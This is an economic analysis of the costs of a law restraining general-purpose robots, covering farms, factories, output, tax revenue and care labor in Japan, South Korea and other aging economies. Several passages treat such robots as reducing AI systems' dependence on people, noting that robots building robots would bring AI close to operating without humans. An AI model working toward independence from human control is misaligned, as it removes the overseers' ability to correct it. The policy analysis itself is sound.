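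Better robots would help villages less than they would help farms. Part-time farmers and others who don't live mainly from farming still run 72.5% of Japanese farms, and in many places they also help maintain shared irrigation channels. Robots could keep growing rice after these farmers are gone, and perhaps clear the channels, but they wouldn't keep the village school or bus route open.

Migrants would gain from restraint. If a robot picked 60% of an orchard's apples, a crew of ten could shrink to four pickers and an overseer, and the other five would lose a season's pay. A study of wages only inside the United States omits that loss, as it omits what the braceros lost after 1964. An estimate of what restraint costs should include the migrants' loss, because part of what the grower pays for hand picking is income for a family in Mexico or Romania.

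### A robot for the rest of the year

None of the picking robots described here is general-purpose, so they would stay legal if only general-purpose robots were restricted. The apple robot is two suction tubes on a trailer and couldn't do unrelated work such as changing a bed. Zhu and colleagues adapted general image-recognition software to find the apples, and that software would stay legal too. A badly drafted law might still cover picking robots if it applied to anything that moves about and has arms.

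Farms also have cheaper ways to save labor. Orchards can use slow-moving platforms to lift workers to the upper branches. A platform pays for itself if it makes workers at least 13% more productive. Growers use platforms mostly for pruning and thinning. Pickers dislike them at harvest because their pay depends on how much they pick, and the slowest person on the platform sets the pace for everyone.

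A picking machine stands idle for most of the year, so a more versatile robot could spread its cost over more hours of work. According to Charlton and colleagues, engineers and growers agree that the most economical machine in the long run would also prune, thin and spray. In the example above, another 1,000 hours of such work would cut the cost of owning the robot from $10 an hour to $5. If the robot picks an apple every 2.5 seconds and one person oversees three robots, the break-even wage would fall from $28 to $14. But a machine with interchangeable orchard tools might achieve these savings without hands that could assemble a motor, so lawmakers could allow it at little risk.

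Small mixed farms would find single-purpose machines hardest to justify. A family with one strawberry greenhouse and a few rice terraces can't afford separate robots to pick fruit, trim leaves, pack boxes and carry crates, but one general-purpose robot might do all four. The family could hire a contractor, and the ministry wants more firms to offer farm work as a service. Contractors could handle jobs that can wait, such as mowing the terrace banks with the remote-controlled mowers that Japanese makers already sell, but they can't serve every farm in the week when strawberries ripen across the district.

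Such families may never buy a general-purpose robot. Even among Japan's farm companies, which are larger and better organized, most types made an operating loss on average between 2020 and 2024. These farms would lose much from a law against such robots only if the robots were very cheap or heavily subsidized.

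## What would factories lose?

Most factory robots would stay legal under a law on general-purpose robots. The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most of them are fixed arms that weld, paint or lift. Factories would lose only the added benefit of robots that can also move around and use their hands.

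Factories could lose much more if a law defined the restricted robots carelessly. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) follows the international standard in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with three or more axes. A law against "multipurpose" robots might therefore ban ordinary welding arms, unless it covered only robots that can also move about.

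### Fixed robots in four aging economies

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The table combines the federation's installation counts with its November 2026 densities, as given in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*.

| Economy | Robot density | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 30,000 | −1% |
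| Germany | 469 | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| Japan | 452 | 36,219 | −19% |
| China | 193 | 354,000 | +20% |
| World | 152 | over 600,000 | +11% |

These densities can't be compared with older ones. The International Federation of Robotics reported a record world average of 162 for 2023 and ranked China third. It now calls 152 a record and ranks China 19th, although Chinese factories have kept adding robots. China's new figure is based on employment data from the national economic census, which presumably counts more workers.

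South Korea has about one robot for every nine manufacturing employees, and China has one for every 52. The International Federation of Robotics thinks the Chinese market is far from saturated and will grow by 5% to 10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese factories could therefore save a lot more labor with machines that would stay legal.

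Korean factories may have less room to do so. Their installations have stayed at about 31,000 robots a year since 2019, perhaps because they are running out of jobs that a fixed arm can do. If so, restraint would hurt South Korea sooner than China. But weak investment by carmakers could also explain the flat numbers, and the federation expects new car-industry projects to take effect in 2027 and 2028.

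### The jobs that arms leave to people

A fixed robot arm works best when the same part arrives in the same place thousands of times. Somebody has to put the part there, so workers in car plants take components out of bins and arrange them in the order the assembly line needs. Other workers reach into the car to fit seats, trim and wiring. A wiring harness, the bundle of cables that connects a car's electrical parts, is floppy and hangs a little differently each time.

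Some of these jobs are also too hard for current humanoids. Harness installation and cockpit assembly will remain obstacles in the near term, according to IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026), a short post from a Chinese technology site. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a similar problem in clothing factories, where a robot separating two pieces of fabric can distort them if it grips too hard and fail to pick them up if it grips too lightly.

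Small batches are also hard to automate, because the setup cost is spread over fewer parts. In a hypothetical case, an engineer charges 2 million yen to set up a robot arm for a new bracket. That adds 10 yen to the cost of each bracket in a run of 200,000, but 4,000 yen in a run of 500. A robot that could learn the job from a short demonstration would avoid most of this cost.

Japan's ministries want 2.21 million robots in small-batch manufacturing by 2040. If each did half of a full-time job, which is only a guess, they would do the work of 1.1 million people, or about a tenth of Japan's manufacturing workforce. Factories would probably lose less than that if robots were restrained, because reaching the target would require them to add about 205,000 robots a year during the 2030s, more than five times the number of industrial robots they installed in 2025.

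Factories also have cheaper ways to automate some of this work. Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center thinks humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but don't walk. If GM bolted one to a workbench, the robot would no longer count as general-purpose, because it couldn't move around. The factory could keep much of the benefit, but AI would still come to rely less on people for physical work.

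Unlike a care home, a factory can move abroad. If Japan alone restrained robots, some manufacturers might expand in countries that allowed them. Japan would lose that production, and robots would still do the work elsewhere.

### Older countries buy more robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, tested whether aging leads factories to automate. They compared how many robots 60 countries added between 1993 and 2014 with how fast each country was aging. They measured aging as the expected change, from 1990 to 2025, in the ratio of people aged 56 or over to people aged 21 to 55. They looked ahead to 2025 because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to consider the future supply of workers.

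A country where that ratio rose by 10 percentage points more than in another typically added 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers. The average country added about three per thousand. Faster aging accounts for about half of Germany's lead over the United States in robot adoption. Across the 60 countries, aging alone explains about 35% of the variation in adoption. The article's introduction gives the figure as "close to a half", which is nearer the 48% that aging and world region explain together.

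Robots might affect a country's age structure, for example if young migrants stopped coming because machines had taken the factory jobs. To rule this out, the economists predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, and got similar results. They also found that aging had no effect on the use of computers or manual machine tools, which suggests that firms were replacing scarce workers rather than buying more equipment of every kind.

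The robot comparison leaves out Japan because the federation changed what it counted as a robot there in 2000. The sample includes South Korea, which was aging fastest and adding the most robots, but the result doesn't depend on it.

The economists' model helps to explain why restraint would come under growing pressure. A factory automates a task if a machine can do it and

W / A > P

where W is the hourly wage, A is how much a worker gets done in an hour compared with the machine, and P is the hourly cost of the machine. Suppose a worker earns 2,400 yen an hour and works twice as fast as a robot. The robot is worth using if it costs less than 1,200 yen an hour. If a shortage of workers raises the wage to 3,000 yen, the robot is worth using at up to 1,500. Restraint would stop the factory from using the robot, but it wouldn't stop the wage from rising. Employers would therefore have more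 to gain each year from getting the law repealed or finding a way around it.

Fast-aging countries also export and patent more automation technology. So the governments under the most pressure to allow robots would include several whose firms make them, and any agreement to restrain robots would need those governments' support.

Aging doesn't reliably predict a single year's orders, however. Installations fell in Japan, South Korea and Germany in 2025, and *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) put the fall across the European Union at 11%. The study also covers two decades of mostly fixed robots, so it can't show how eagerly factories would buy mobile ones, which must be shown to work on different tasks.

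### What happened to productivity

Acemoglu and Restrepo also examined value added per worker in 24 countries between 1995 and 2007. Aging could lower it by leaving fewer workers in their physical prime, or raise it by encouraging automation.

They found that with 10 percentage points more aging, productivity rose by 16% in an industry that could easily use robots, such as metal products, relative to one that could hardly use them, such as farming. That estimate uses the birth-rate method; their simpler comparison gives about 10%.

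Estimated productivity in the average industry fell by 1.9%, but the margin of error included a small rise. Automation may therefore have protected some industries from the effects of aging without making the whole economy more productive. Workers' share of income also fell, most of all in the industries best suited to robots.

Restraint wouldn't undo these gains, since they came from fixed robots and other machines that would stay legal. But it could prevent similar gains later in industries where fixed arms can't do the work. Whether general-purpose robots would bring those gains depends on how well they work, which factories have only begun to find out.

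### What humanoids have done so far

Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, has published some of the more detailed results. By July 2026 its humanoid could fit self-tapping nuts on a car production line with a 98% success rate, up from 90.2% four months earlier, according to Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026). It sorted flexible parts with 90% success. The robots kept to a 76-second cycle but still needed human help, according to Parolari's *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (2026).

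In early November, Xiaomi announced that its latest robot had taken on an eight-hour factory shift for the first time, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026). Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) reports that two robots covered the shift and that there were doubts about how much they did autonomously in the company's video. If the two shared a job that one person normally does, each did at most half a person's work.

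An eight-hour shift has room for about 379 cycles of 76 seconds. If each cycle is one attempt, a robot with a 98% success rate fails about eight times a shift, and one with a 90.2% success rate fails about 37 times. If a person needs two minutes to fix each failure, one person could look after about 30 of the better robots but only six of the worse ones, provided they didn't fail at the same time. Raising the success rate from 90% to 98% would therefore remove most of the human labor that the robots need.

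At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, humanoid robots from the American company Figure move components from containers into trolleys. "They're still slower than humans," Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, said in August 2026, according to Carscoops. BMW did not say how much slower. Speed matters less in this job than on the assembly line, because a robot that fills trolleys can work ahead during the night. On the line, a robot that needs 90 seconds at a station that allows 76 would hold up every car behind it.

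Small workshops need robots that can adapt quickly, since they can't spend four months improving a robot's performance with one kind of nut. A test outside factories gives some idea of how far robots have to go. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots succeeded in 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 homes that were new to them, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behavior. Even with that large improvement, a workshop couldn't rely on a robot that failed nearly half the time.

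Companies' plans are much bigger than these results. UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, opened a factory in Liuzhou in September that aims for a capacity of more than 10,000 humanoid and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Supplying Japan's small-batch target would take about 20 such factories, each making 10,000 robots a year. Audi is testing robots that put parts in order for assembly, but Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

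On this evidence, factories would lose very little output under a ban today. They could lose much more under a ban that lasted through the 2030s, particularly in South Korea, if robots became reliable enough to do final assembly and switch between small batches.

### Cars, chips and more robots

A factory robot may already be part of the AI supply chain, whereas a robot that folds laundry in a care home would have to be moved to contribute to it. According to Xinhua, China's electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 industrial robots in 2025, more than any other Chinese industry, while carmakers installed 78,900. Electronics factories make chips and servers as well as televisions and washing machines.

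General-purpose robots may soon enter chip factories too. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, plans to start testing Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid in early 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le robot humanoïde Atlas de Boston Dynamics sera testé dans une usine* (2026). If Atlas eventually took over a technician's job there, the company would gain economically by needing one fewer worker, but any AI system that relied on its chips would also physically depend on one fewer person.

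Car factories can switch to building robots, as Tesla is doing in California, so using robots in them may be less safe than it looks. Anyone setting rules for particular sites would therefore have to keep track of what each factory makes and how quickly it could make something else.

It would also be hard to delay restraint until the robots become useful. While a robot needs help eight times a shift, people have to stay in the factory, which limits both the owner's savings and AI's independence. As failures become rarer, both increase because fewer people have to stay.

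## How much growth and tax revenue would be lost?

When workers retire faster than young people replace them, a country produces less unless each remaining worker produces more. Economists often describe this with a production function, a formula that links a country's output to the labor and equipment it uses. A simple version with robots added is

Y = A K^a (L + R)^(1−a)

Y is yearly output, K is capital (buildings, machines and other equipment), and L is the number of people working. R is the work robots do, measured in worker-equivalents, and A is how productively the country uses all of these. The exponent a is roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which economists usually put at about a third. Losing 1% of workers then lowers output by only about 0.67%, because the remaining workers have more equipment each.

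### Ten million robots in the formula

Japan had 68.79 million employed people in October 2026, seasonally adjusted, according to Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026). If the government gets its 10 million robots by 2040 and each does half of one person's job, they would add 5 million worker-equivalents, making the labor supply 1.073 times as large (73.79 ÷ 68.79). Raising 1.073 to the power of two-thirds gives 1.048, so output in 2040 would be 4.8% higher than without the robots. The table shows how much the result depends on what each robot can do.

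| Work done by each robot | Worker-equivalents | Output in 2040 | Growth per year, 2026–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a job | 1 million | +1.0% | +0.07 points |
| Half a job | 5 million | +4.8% | +0.33 points |
| A whole job | 10 million | +9.5% | +0.65 points |
| Three jobs, working day and night | 30 million | +27% | +1.7 points |

The table leaves out what the robots cost. Japan's economy produces more than 600 trillion yen a year, so a 4.8% gain is worth roughly 30 trillion yen, or 3 million yen per robot. If buying, powering and repairing each robot cost that much a year, the country would be no better off. A robot that did a tenth of a job would have to cost less than about 600,000 yen a year for the country to gain.

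The table also includes all 10 million robots, though those without arms would stay legal. If half of them had arms, restraint would cost 2.4% of output instead of 4.8%.

Other simplifications understate the loss. The formula holds the number of buildings and other machines fixed. If firms added them in proportion to the extra labor, 5 million worker-equivalents would raise output by 7.3%. Japan will also have fewer workers in 2040 than now, so the same robots would be a larger addition relative to the workforce.

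The formula also assumes that saved labor becomes extra output. Generative AI has cut South Korean workers' hours by 3.8%, according to Kim's *Bank of Korea report* in The Herald Business, but the central bank found no correlation between the time saved and growth in output. The same could happen with robots. A robot that frees a shop assistant for two hours a day benefits the shop only if she has something useful to do in that time.

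### Eleven million missing workers

Recruit Works Institute's *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan* forecasts a shortage of 11 million workers in 2040, the best-known estimate of Japan's future labor shortage. The total includes 1.1 million factory workers, 998,000 drivers and other transport workers, and 580,000 care workers. The institute belongs to Recruit, a staffing and job-advertising company.

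The institute forecast demand for workers from past relationships between each industry's output, wages, working hours and employment. It forecast supply by estimating the share of each age group and sex that would work and multiplying those shares by the official population projection. It expects demand of 68.7 million workers in 2040 and a supply of 57.7 million. For the demand forecast, it assumed that the economy would hardly grow, so faster growth would widen the gap.

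Demand of 68.7 million is almost exactly the number of people working in Japan today, so the forecast shortage is about the same as the fall in the workforce that the institute expects. The institute thought the supply of workers would level off after 2022 and drop steeply from around 2027. So far employment has kept rising. It reached 69 million in October 2026 before seasonal adjustment, the highest since comparable records began in 1953, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on the October labor survey (2026). It had risen by 350,000 in a year while the population aged 15 and over fell by 170,000. The drop may still come, but Japan would have to lose nearly 800,000 workers a year from now on to reach 57.7 million by 2040.

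Other forecasters disagree about how many people will work. Matsuoka and Hayakawa (2026) of the Nomura Research Institute also arrive at a shortage of about 11 million. Chuo University's *Labor Market Future Forecasts 2035* (2024), a joint project with Persol, another staffing group, projects that employment will keep rising until 2035, but still projects a shortage that year of 17.75 million hours of work a day, equal to 3.84 million workers. Recruit Works Institute puts the shortage that year at 6.8 million.

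Only some forecasts account for new machines. The economy ministry's *Revised Estimate of the Employment Structure in 2040* (2026) does. *Whose Jobs Will AI Take?* (2026), by Takuya Hoshino of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, does too, and it separates AI software from physical AI such as robots.

| Forecast for 2040 | Balance of workers | What machines contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit Works Institute | 11.0 million short | No separate estimate |
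| Economy ministry | No large shortage overall | AI, robots and better-trained workers together save about 2 million workers |
| Hoshino, without AI | 8.1 million short | Nothing |
| Hoshino, AI software only | 2.3 million too many | Software does 15% of the work |
| Hoshino, software and physical AI | 7.5 million too many | Machines do a further 7.5% |

Japan's economy ministry expects 63 million people to be working in 2040, while Recruit Works Institute expects 57.7 million. The difference equals about half of the 11 million-worker shortage the institute projects. If today's workforce shrank to 57.7 million and nothing else changed, output would fall by 11%, and robots doing the work of 5 million people would recover almost half of the loss. If it shrank only to 63 million, output would fall by 5.7%, and the same robots would recover nearly all of the loss.

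The ministry's estimate of 2 million workers saved comes from a cautious model. In *Advances in AI and Robot Technology and an Estimate of the 2040 Industrial Structure*, Fukao (2025) explains that the modelers asked leading Japanese scientists and engineers what AI and robots would be able to do in 2030 and 2040, and got 13 usable replies. They then assumed that a firm with 500 employees would adopt a technology eight years after it first paid for itself, and that smaller firms would take longer. A robot that first pays for itself in 2033 would save no labor by 2040. Care homes adopt robots slowly in this model because only 15% of care workers work at sites with 100 or more staff, compared with 51% in medicine.

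The ministry expects Japan to need 2 million people in carrying jobs in 2040, compared with 2.4 million without AI and robots. If the technology advances faster, the number could drop to 1.3 million.

### What robots add to AI software

Hoshino's forecast comes closest to estimating what Japan would lose by forgoing robots. In it, physical AI raises Japan's 2040 labor surplus from 2.3 million workers to 7.5 million. That gain of 5.2 million is close to the 5 million in the worked example, but Hoshino assumed that physical AI could eventually replace 15% of all work and that half of this would happen by 2040. He chose the 15% after reviewing earlier research, so the close match is partly luck.

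A law restraining general-purpose robots would leave much of his 5.2 million unaffected, because his physical AI includes self-driving vehicles and collaborative robots bolted to factory benches, which are not general-purpose robots. The largest shortage he finds is in care facilities, where he forecasts that Japan will lack 610,000 workers in 2050 whether or not robots spread. His method treats physical contact with people as work that machines can't take over, so the forecast would be wrong if robots became able to lift and wash residents.

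Despite his overall surplus, with AI software alone some occupations would be 2.9 million workers short in 2040, while others, mostly clerical, would have 5.2 million too many. Physical AI would cut the shortages to 1.1 million, so only 1.8 million of its 5.2 million worker-equivalents would fill gaps. The rest would do work for which people were available. If those people found no other work, the formula would give a gain from robots of about 1.7% of output instead of nearly 5%. If they moved into jobs where workers were scarce, the gain would be larger, but the country could also manage better without robots.

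Physical AI improves Hoshino's balance by 0.6 million workers in 2030 but by 10.7 million in 2050, so a limit that lasted until 2050 would cost more than the worked example suggests.

### Estimates of what aging costs

Most economic forecasts for aging countries don't estimate the effect of robots. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, projects that growth in output per person will slow from 1% a year in 2006–2019 to 0.6% a year in 2024–2060, according to a summary of its *Employment Outlook* (2025). Erste Group's *Population ageing will weigh on economic growth among OECD countries* reports that output per person would be 25% higher in 2060 than now, compared with 47% higher if populations weren't aging. Aging would therefore reduce output per person in 2060 by about 15%.

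The OECD's economists calculated that 15% by assuming that productivity would keep growing at its current rate, so it doesn't measure the cost of restraining robots. Robots might make up some of the loss, but so might later retirement. The OECD thinks its members could avoid much of the slowdown if older workers left their jobs as rarely as they do in the countries with the lowest departure rates. It also warned in an editorial against easy answers, such as expecting AI to solve the problem.

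South Korea faces a steeper decline. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the country's labor force to shrink by more than a quarter by 2050, according to its staff in IPS's *South Korea's Rapid Aging Doesn’t Have to Be Economic Destiny* (2025). It expects this to lower potential growth, the rate the economy can sustain, by an average of 0.67 percentage points a year. The production function gives a similar result. If labor falls by a quarter over 25 years and nothing else changes, growth is about 0.77 points a year lower. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, expects trend employment to start falling in 2032, according to Asia Business Daily's *Trend Number of Employed Persons to Decline from 2032*. In an earlier study, a researcher at the bank warned that total output would start to shrink in the 2040s if productivity did not improve (Asia Business Daily's *Bank of Korea's Warning*).

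The Bank of Korea estimates that aging alone would make South Korea's economy 16.5% smaller by 2050, but only 5.9% smaller with AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?*. The 5.9% figure seems to come from the most optimistic scenario. The bank estimates that AI would add between 4.2% and 12.6% to output, and only the top of that range reduces the loss to about 6%. At the bottom, the economy would still be 13% smaller. These estimates cover AI in general, so they don't show how much South Korea would lose if it used AI software without general-purpose robots.

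### Total output and output per person

A country with a shrinking population can produce less in total while its people get richer. In the pessimistic scenario from Japan's economy ministry, total output grows by only 0.1% a year up to 2040, but output per person grows by 0.6% a year because the population falls by about 0.6% a year.

Under the forecast of 57.7 million workers in 2040, if nothing else changed, Japan's total output would be 11% lower than today, but output per person would be only about 3% lower. Under the forecast of 63 million, output per person would be about 3% higher, because fewer people would share the same buildings and machines. Fukao argues that governments should judge an economy by output per person. This measure is a reasonable guide to living standards, but old people need more care than average, which would use up part of the gain.

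Robots don't change the size of the population, so restraining them would lower total output and output per person by the same percentage. Total output matters separately because some costs, such as government debt, don't shrink with the population. Japan's government owes more than twice the country's yearly output. If robots raised output by 4.8%, a debt equal to 200% of output would fall to about 191%.

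In the ministry's optimistic scenario, output grows by 1.7% a year, 1.6 points faster than in the pessimistic one. Under the formula used here, the 2 million workers saved by AI, robots and training would account for only about a tenth of a point of that gap. Most of the gap depends on firms investing far more in Japan than they do now. Some of that investment would go into robots, but much of it would still happen under a restraint law.

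### Has aging slowed growth so far?

Some economists doubt that aging makes people poorer. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Secular Stagnation?*, compared growth in output per person in 169 countries from 1990 to 2015. They measured aging as the change in the ratio of people over 50 to people aged 20 to 49, and found no sign that faster-aging countries grew more slowly. After they adjusted for each country's starting income, population, age structure and world region, output per person grew by about 8% more over the 25 years in countries where the ratio rose by 10 percentage points more.

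They suggest that automation explains this. The production function above holds a fixed, but in their model a rises when firms that are short of workers automate more tasks. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has ten times as much capital as labor, measured in units that can do the same tasks. If it loses 10% of its workers and a stays at one-third, output falls by about 7%. If firms respond by automating another 3% of tasks, raising a to 0.363, output returns to its original level. This calculation leaves out the cost of automating the tasks.

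If this explanation is right, restraining robots could cost more than the worked example suggests, but only where fixed machines, which would stay legal, can't do the work.

The evidence is weaker for the countries that matter most here. Among 35 OECD members, the adjusted comparison gives an effect close to zero, but a 10-point rise in the ratio could have changed output per person by anywhere from -6% to +7%. The birth-rate method gave a positive effect, but it assumes that birth rates between 1960 and 1980 affected later growth only through the ratio.

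Acemoglu and Restrepo still found no negative link between aging and economic growth after adding the years from 1965 to 1990. Factories had few robots for most of that time, so robots can't be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that robots caused the pattern.

Other studies found that aging does harm growth. Studies by James Feyrer and by Thomas Lindh and Bo Malmberg, using data from before 1990, found some evidence that a larger share of people over 50 lowers output per person. In a 2023 study of American states between 1980 and 2010, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell found that where the share of people aged 60 or over rose by 10%, output per person ended up 5.5% lower. About two-thirds of the loss came from slower productivity growth, and the rest from fewer people working.

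Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that American states use similar technology, so a fast-aging state doesn't automate much more than its neighbors. If so, both results could be correct, and the comparison of states would show what aging does when automation doesn't respond to it, roughly as in a country that restrains robots. This reading is speculative because states differ from countries in many other ways. For example, workers can move from Maine to Texas more easily than from Japan to Thailand, and a state that loses its most productive workers will look as if aging had harmed it.

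Japan's slowdown may have had little to do with aging. Fukao attributes most of the fall in Japanese productivity growth since the 2000s to weak investment in equipment and training. He thinks investment was weak partly because many women and older people took jobs in the 2010s, which gave firms cheap labor and less need to buy machines. As that supply of workers runs out, firms will have a stronger reason to invest, and a law restraining general-purpose robots would take away one of the things they could invest in.

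### A delay compared with a permanent ban

If restraint only delayed robots, Japan's yearly output would eventually catch up to what it would have been without the law. Suppose the gain from robots builds up to 4.8% of output over 14 years and then stays there. Starting ten years later would cost a total of 48% of one year's output (10 × 4.8%), or about 300 trillion yen at the economy's current size. A permanent ban would cost roughly 30 trillion yen every year.

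This difference can be hard to see in growth rates. In both cases, growth would be 0.33 percentage points a year lower during the first decade. But in the case of a delay, growth would later be higher than without the law, as Japan caught up.

A ten-year law might delay robots by more or less than ten years. Japanese manufacturers would lose the sales and data they need to improve their robots, so they might be far behind when the law ended. But if other countries had kept developing robots, Japan could then import better and cheaper ones than it had given up, and firms could install them faster.

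This calculation no longer holds if robots can build more robots, because the number of worker-equivalents would then keep growing past 5 million or 30 million. With 100 million, Japan's output would be 82% higher even without any new buildings or other machines, and robots could build those too. Forethought argues that cheap physical labor on this scale could give everyone the material comfort that only the richest people have now. A ten-year delay would then cost far more than half a year's output. But the same robots would also bring AI close to being able to operate without people.

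### Pensions, care and taxes on work

Aging strains public budgets because governments pay for most pensions, health care and long-term care, and raise much of the money from workers. The OECD's secretary-general said in Accounting Times' *Late retirement increasingly likely as populations age OECD warns* that by 2060, yearly public spending on pensions and health in OECD countries will have risen by 3% of output and the working-age population will have fallen by 8%. The Bank of Korea expects South Korea's spending on pensions and medical care to reach 20% of output by 2050.

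The increase is smaller in the European Union. The European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report projects that public spending on pensions, health, long-term care and education will rise from about 24% of output in 2022 to between 25% and 26% in 2070. One reason is that many governments have already made future pensions less generous. The commission's economists assume a steady rate of productivity growth and don't estimate how much robots contribute to it.

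In Japan, workers and employers pay contributions of about 30% of wages, which fund more than half of social security. No one pays contributions on a robot's work. At roughly Japanese rates, an employee who earns 4 million yen a year pays 600,000 yen in contributions and 200,000 yen in taxes on her income, and her employer pays another 600,000 yen in contributions. The state receives 1.4 million yen, and she costs her employer 4.6 million.

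If robots instead do the same work for 3 million yen a year, the employer makes an extra 1.6 million yen in profit and pays about 30% of it, or 480,000 yen, in tax. Some of the 3 million yen goes to workers who make and maintain the robots. Fukao provisionally assumes that labor makes up 38% of the cost of work done with AI and robots, compared with 62% when people do it. If the workers who make and maintain the robots live in Japan and pay tax at the same rate as the first employee, the state collects another 350,000 yen, for a total of 830,000 yen. That is about 40% less than when a person did the job. If the robots and their software come from abroad, the state might collect little more than the 480,000 yen.

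At these rates, the 30 trillion yen of extra output in the worked example would raise between 3 trillion and 5.5 trillion yen a year in tax, or less than 1% of Japan's output. The same output from human workers would raise about 9 trillion. Sales taxes would add revenue in both cases. If robots cost nearly as much as their work was worth, there would be hardly any profit to tax.

Restraint would lower tax revenue if nobody did the work in the robots' place, because the state would lose the 480,000 or 830,000 yen that the robots would have brought in. If restraint instead keeps someone in work who would otherwise be unemployed, the state collects 1.4 million yen and saves on benefits, which improves the budget. Hoshino's forecast suggests that Japan could face both situations at once, with a shortage of cooks and a surplus of clerks.

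Part of what the employee pays entitles her to a pension, which the state will have to fund later. The state owes a robot no pension, so in the long run the gap between taxing people and taxing robots is smaller than these sums suggest. But the state has to pay today's pensioners now, and a pension due in 2065 doesn't make that harder.

Robots could also reduce state spending. Replacing 40,000 to 544,000 care posts, the range estimated earlier for 2040, would save care providers 0.2 trillion to 2.5 trillion yen a year before paying for the robots, assuming each post costs 4.6 million yen a year. The state sets care fees, so it could claim some of the saving by lowering them. At the upper end, this would help the budget almost as much as the extra tax revenue.

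A government that allowed robots could adapt its taxes to them. Chicago Policy Review's *The Older, the Better* notes that payroll and income taxes fund over 80% of the American federal budget, and suggests shifting some of the tax burden from workers to automated equipment. This shift would be hard if most of the profit went to a few foreign companies. Fukao thinks it is too early to tell whether competition will make AI and robots cheap for their users or whether a few firms will keep prices high and take most of the gain. In the second case, Japan would lose less by going without the robots, because much of the extra income would not have reached its people or its treasury.

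## Would higher wages or immigration end the shortages without robots?

Economists distrust forecasts of labor shortages many years ahead because a shortage depends on the pay that employers offer. If a forecast doesn't allow pay to rise, the gap it predicts is a result of low pay, like a queue for underpriced concert tickets, rather than a physical limit. On this view, restraining robots would make care and goods more expensive, but Japan could still find people to do essential work.

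Past forecasts give some reason for this distrust. In 2019, a labor ministry study group projected that Japan's workforce would shrink 20% from 2017 to 2040 if the economy didn't grow and women and older people still had trouble finding jobs (The Japan Times, 2019). The economy ministry now expects a fall of only 6% from 2022 to 2040, though it assumes strong investment. The care workforce grew from 549,000 in 2000 to 2.15 million in 2022.

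One counterargument is that higher pay mostly moves workers between employers. Japan's health ministry has projected that health and welfare will need 10.6 million workers in 2040, up from 8.2 million in 2018. If 63 million people are working by then, all other industries together will have 52.4 million workers, 9% fewer than in 2018. Some restaurants, shops and building firms would have to charge more, serve fewer people or close, and higher wages would determine which ones.

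Care is a partial exception, because hiring care workers lets some other people keep their jobs. In 2022, 106,000 people in Japan left their jobs because they couldn't combine work with looking after their parents, according to The Japan News' *Nursing care workers in Japan fall to 2.13 million* (2025). The care workforce has to grow by about 37,000 a year to meet Japan's needs in 2040. One care worker looks after several old people, so if each new care worker allowed even one relative to stay in a job, the rest of the economy would have no fewer workers.

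### Care pay and the fees behind it

Japan's government sets the fees for care, so a care home can't raise its prices to pay for higher wages. According to the health ministry, full-time care workers earned an average of 314,000 yen a month including bonuses in 2025, which was 82,000 yen less than the average for employees in all industries. The gap was 59,000 yen in 2020. Care workers earn only 28,000 yen less than employees of firms with 10 to 99 workers, which may be the more realistic alternative for many of them.

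The government helped widen the gap. When it revised the fees in 2024, it aimed to raise care workers' base pay by 2.5% that year and 2.0% the next, while unions in other industries won rises of about 3.6% and 3.7%. The care workforce had already shrunk by 28,000 in fiscal 2023, its first fall since the insurance system began in 2000, and it didn't recover in fiscal 2024.

Home help shows the effect of fixed fees most clearly. Employers had 14 openings for every applicant in fiscal 2023, and the government then cut the fees. The Japan News reported that profits from home care fell by nearly two-thirds at Co-op Aichi, a cooperative in Nagoya, which sends helpers only half as often as clients want. A business free to set its own prices would charge more and use the money to recruit. Part of today's care shortage therefore results from a price control. The government has begun to change it,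 with an extra fee revision in June 2026 that put more money into pay.

### How many workers would higher pay bring?

Raising care fees doesn't guarantee that workers get the money. Kondo (2019), in *Impact of Increased Long-Term Care Insurance Payments on Employment and Wages*, studied a 2012 change in the regional premiums added to those fees. The change raised the price of care by up to 4.2% in some places and lowered it by up to 2.8% in others. Where the premium rose, providers didn't hire more people, and their workers didn't earn more or work longer hours. Since pay didn't change, the study can't show how workers would respond to a raise. The government now requires employers who claim its pay supplements to spend a minimum share of that money on monthly wages.

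Care employers now have more trouble attracting staff than keeping them, so higher pay might not do much more for retention. In the survey that the health ministry uses, the share of care workers who quit in a year fell from 21.6% in 2007 to 12.4% in 2024, below the 14.2% for all industries. Annual hiring fell even further over the same period, from 27.4% of the care workforce to 14.3%.

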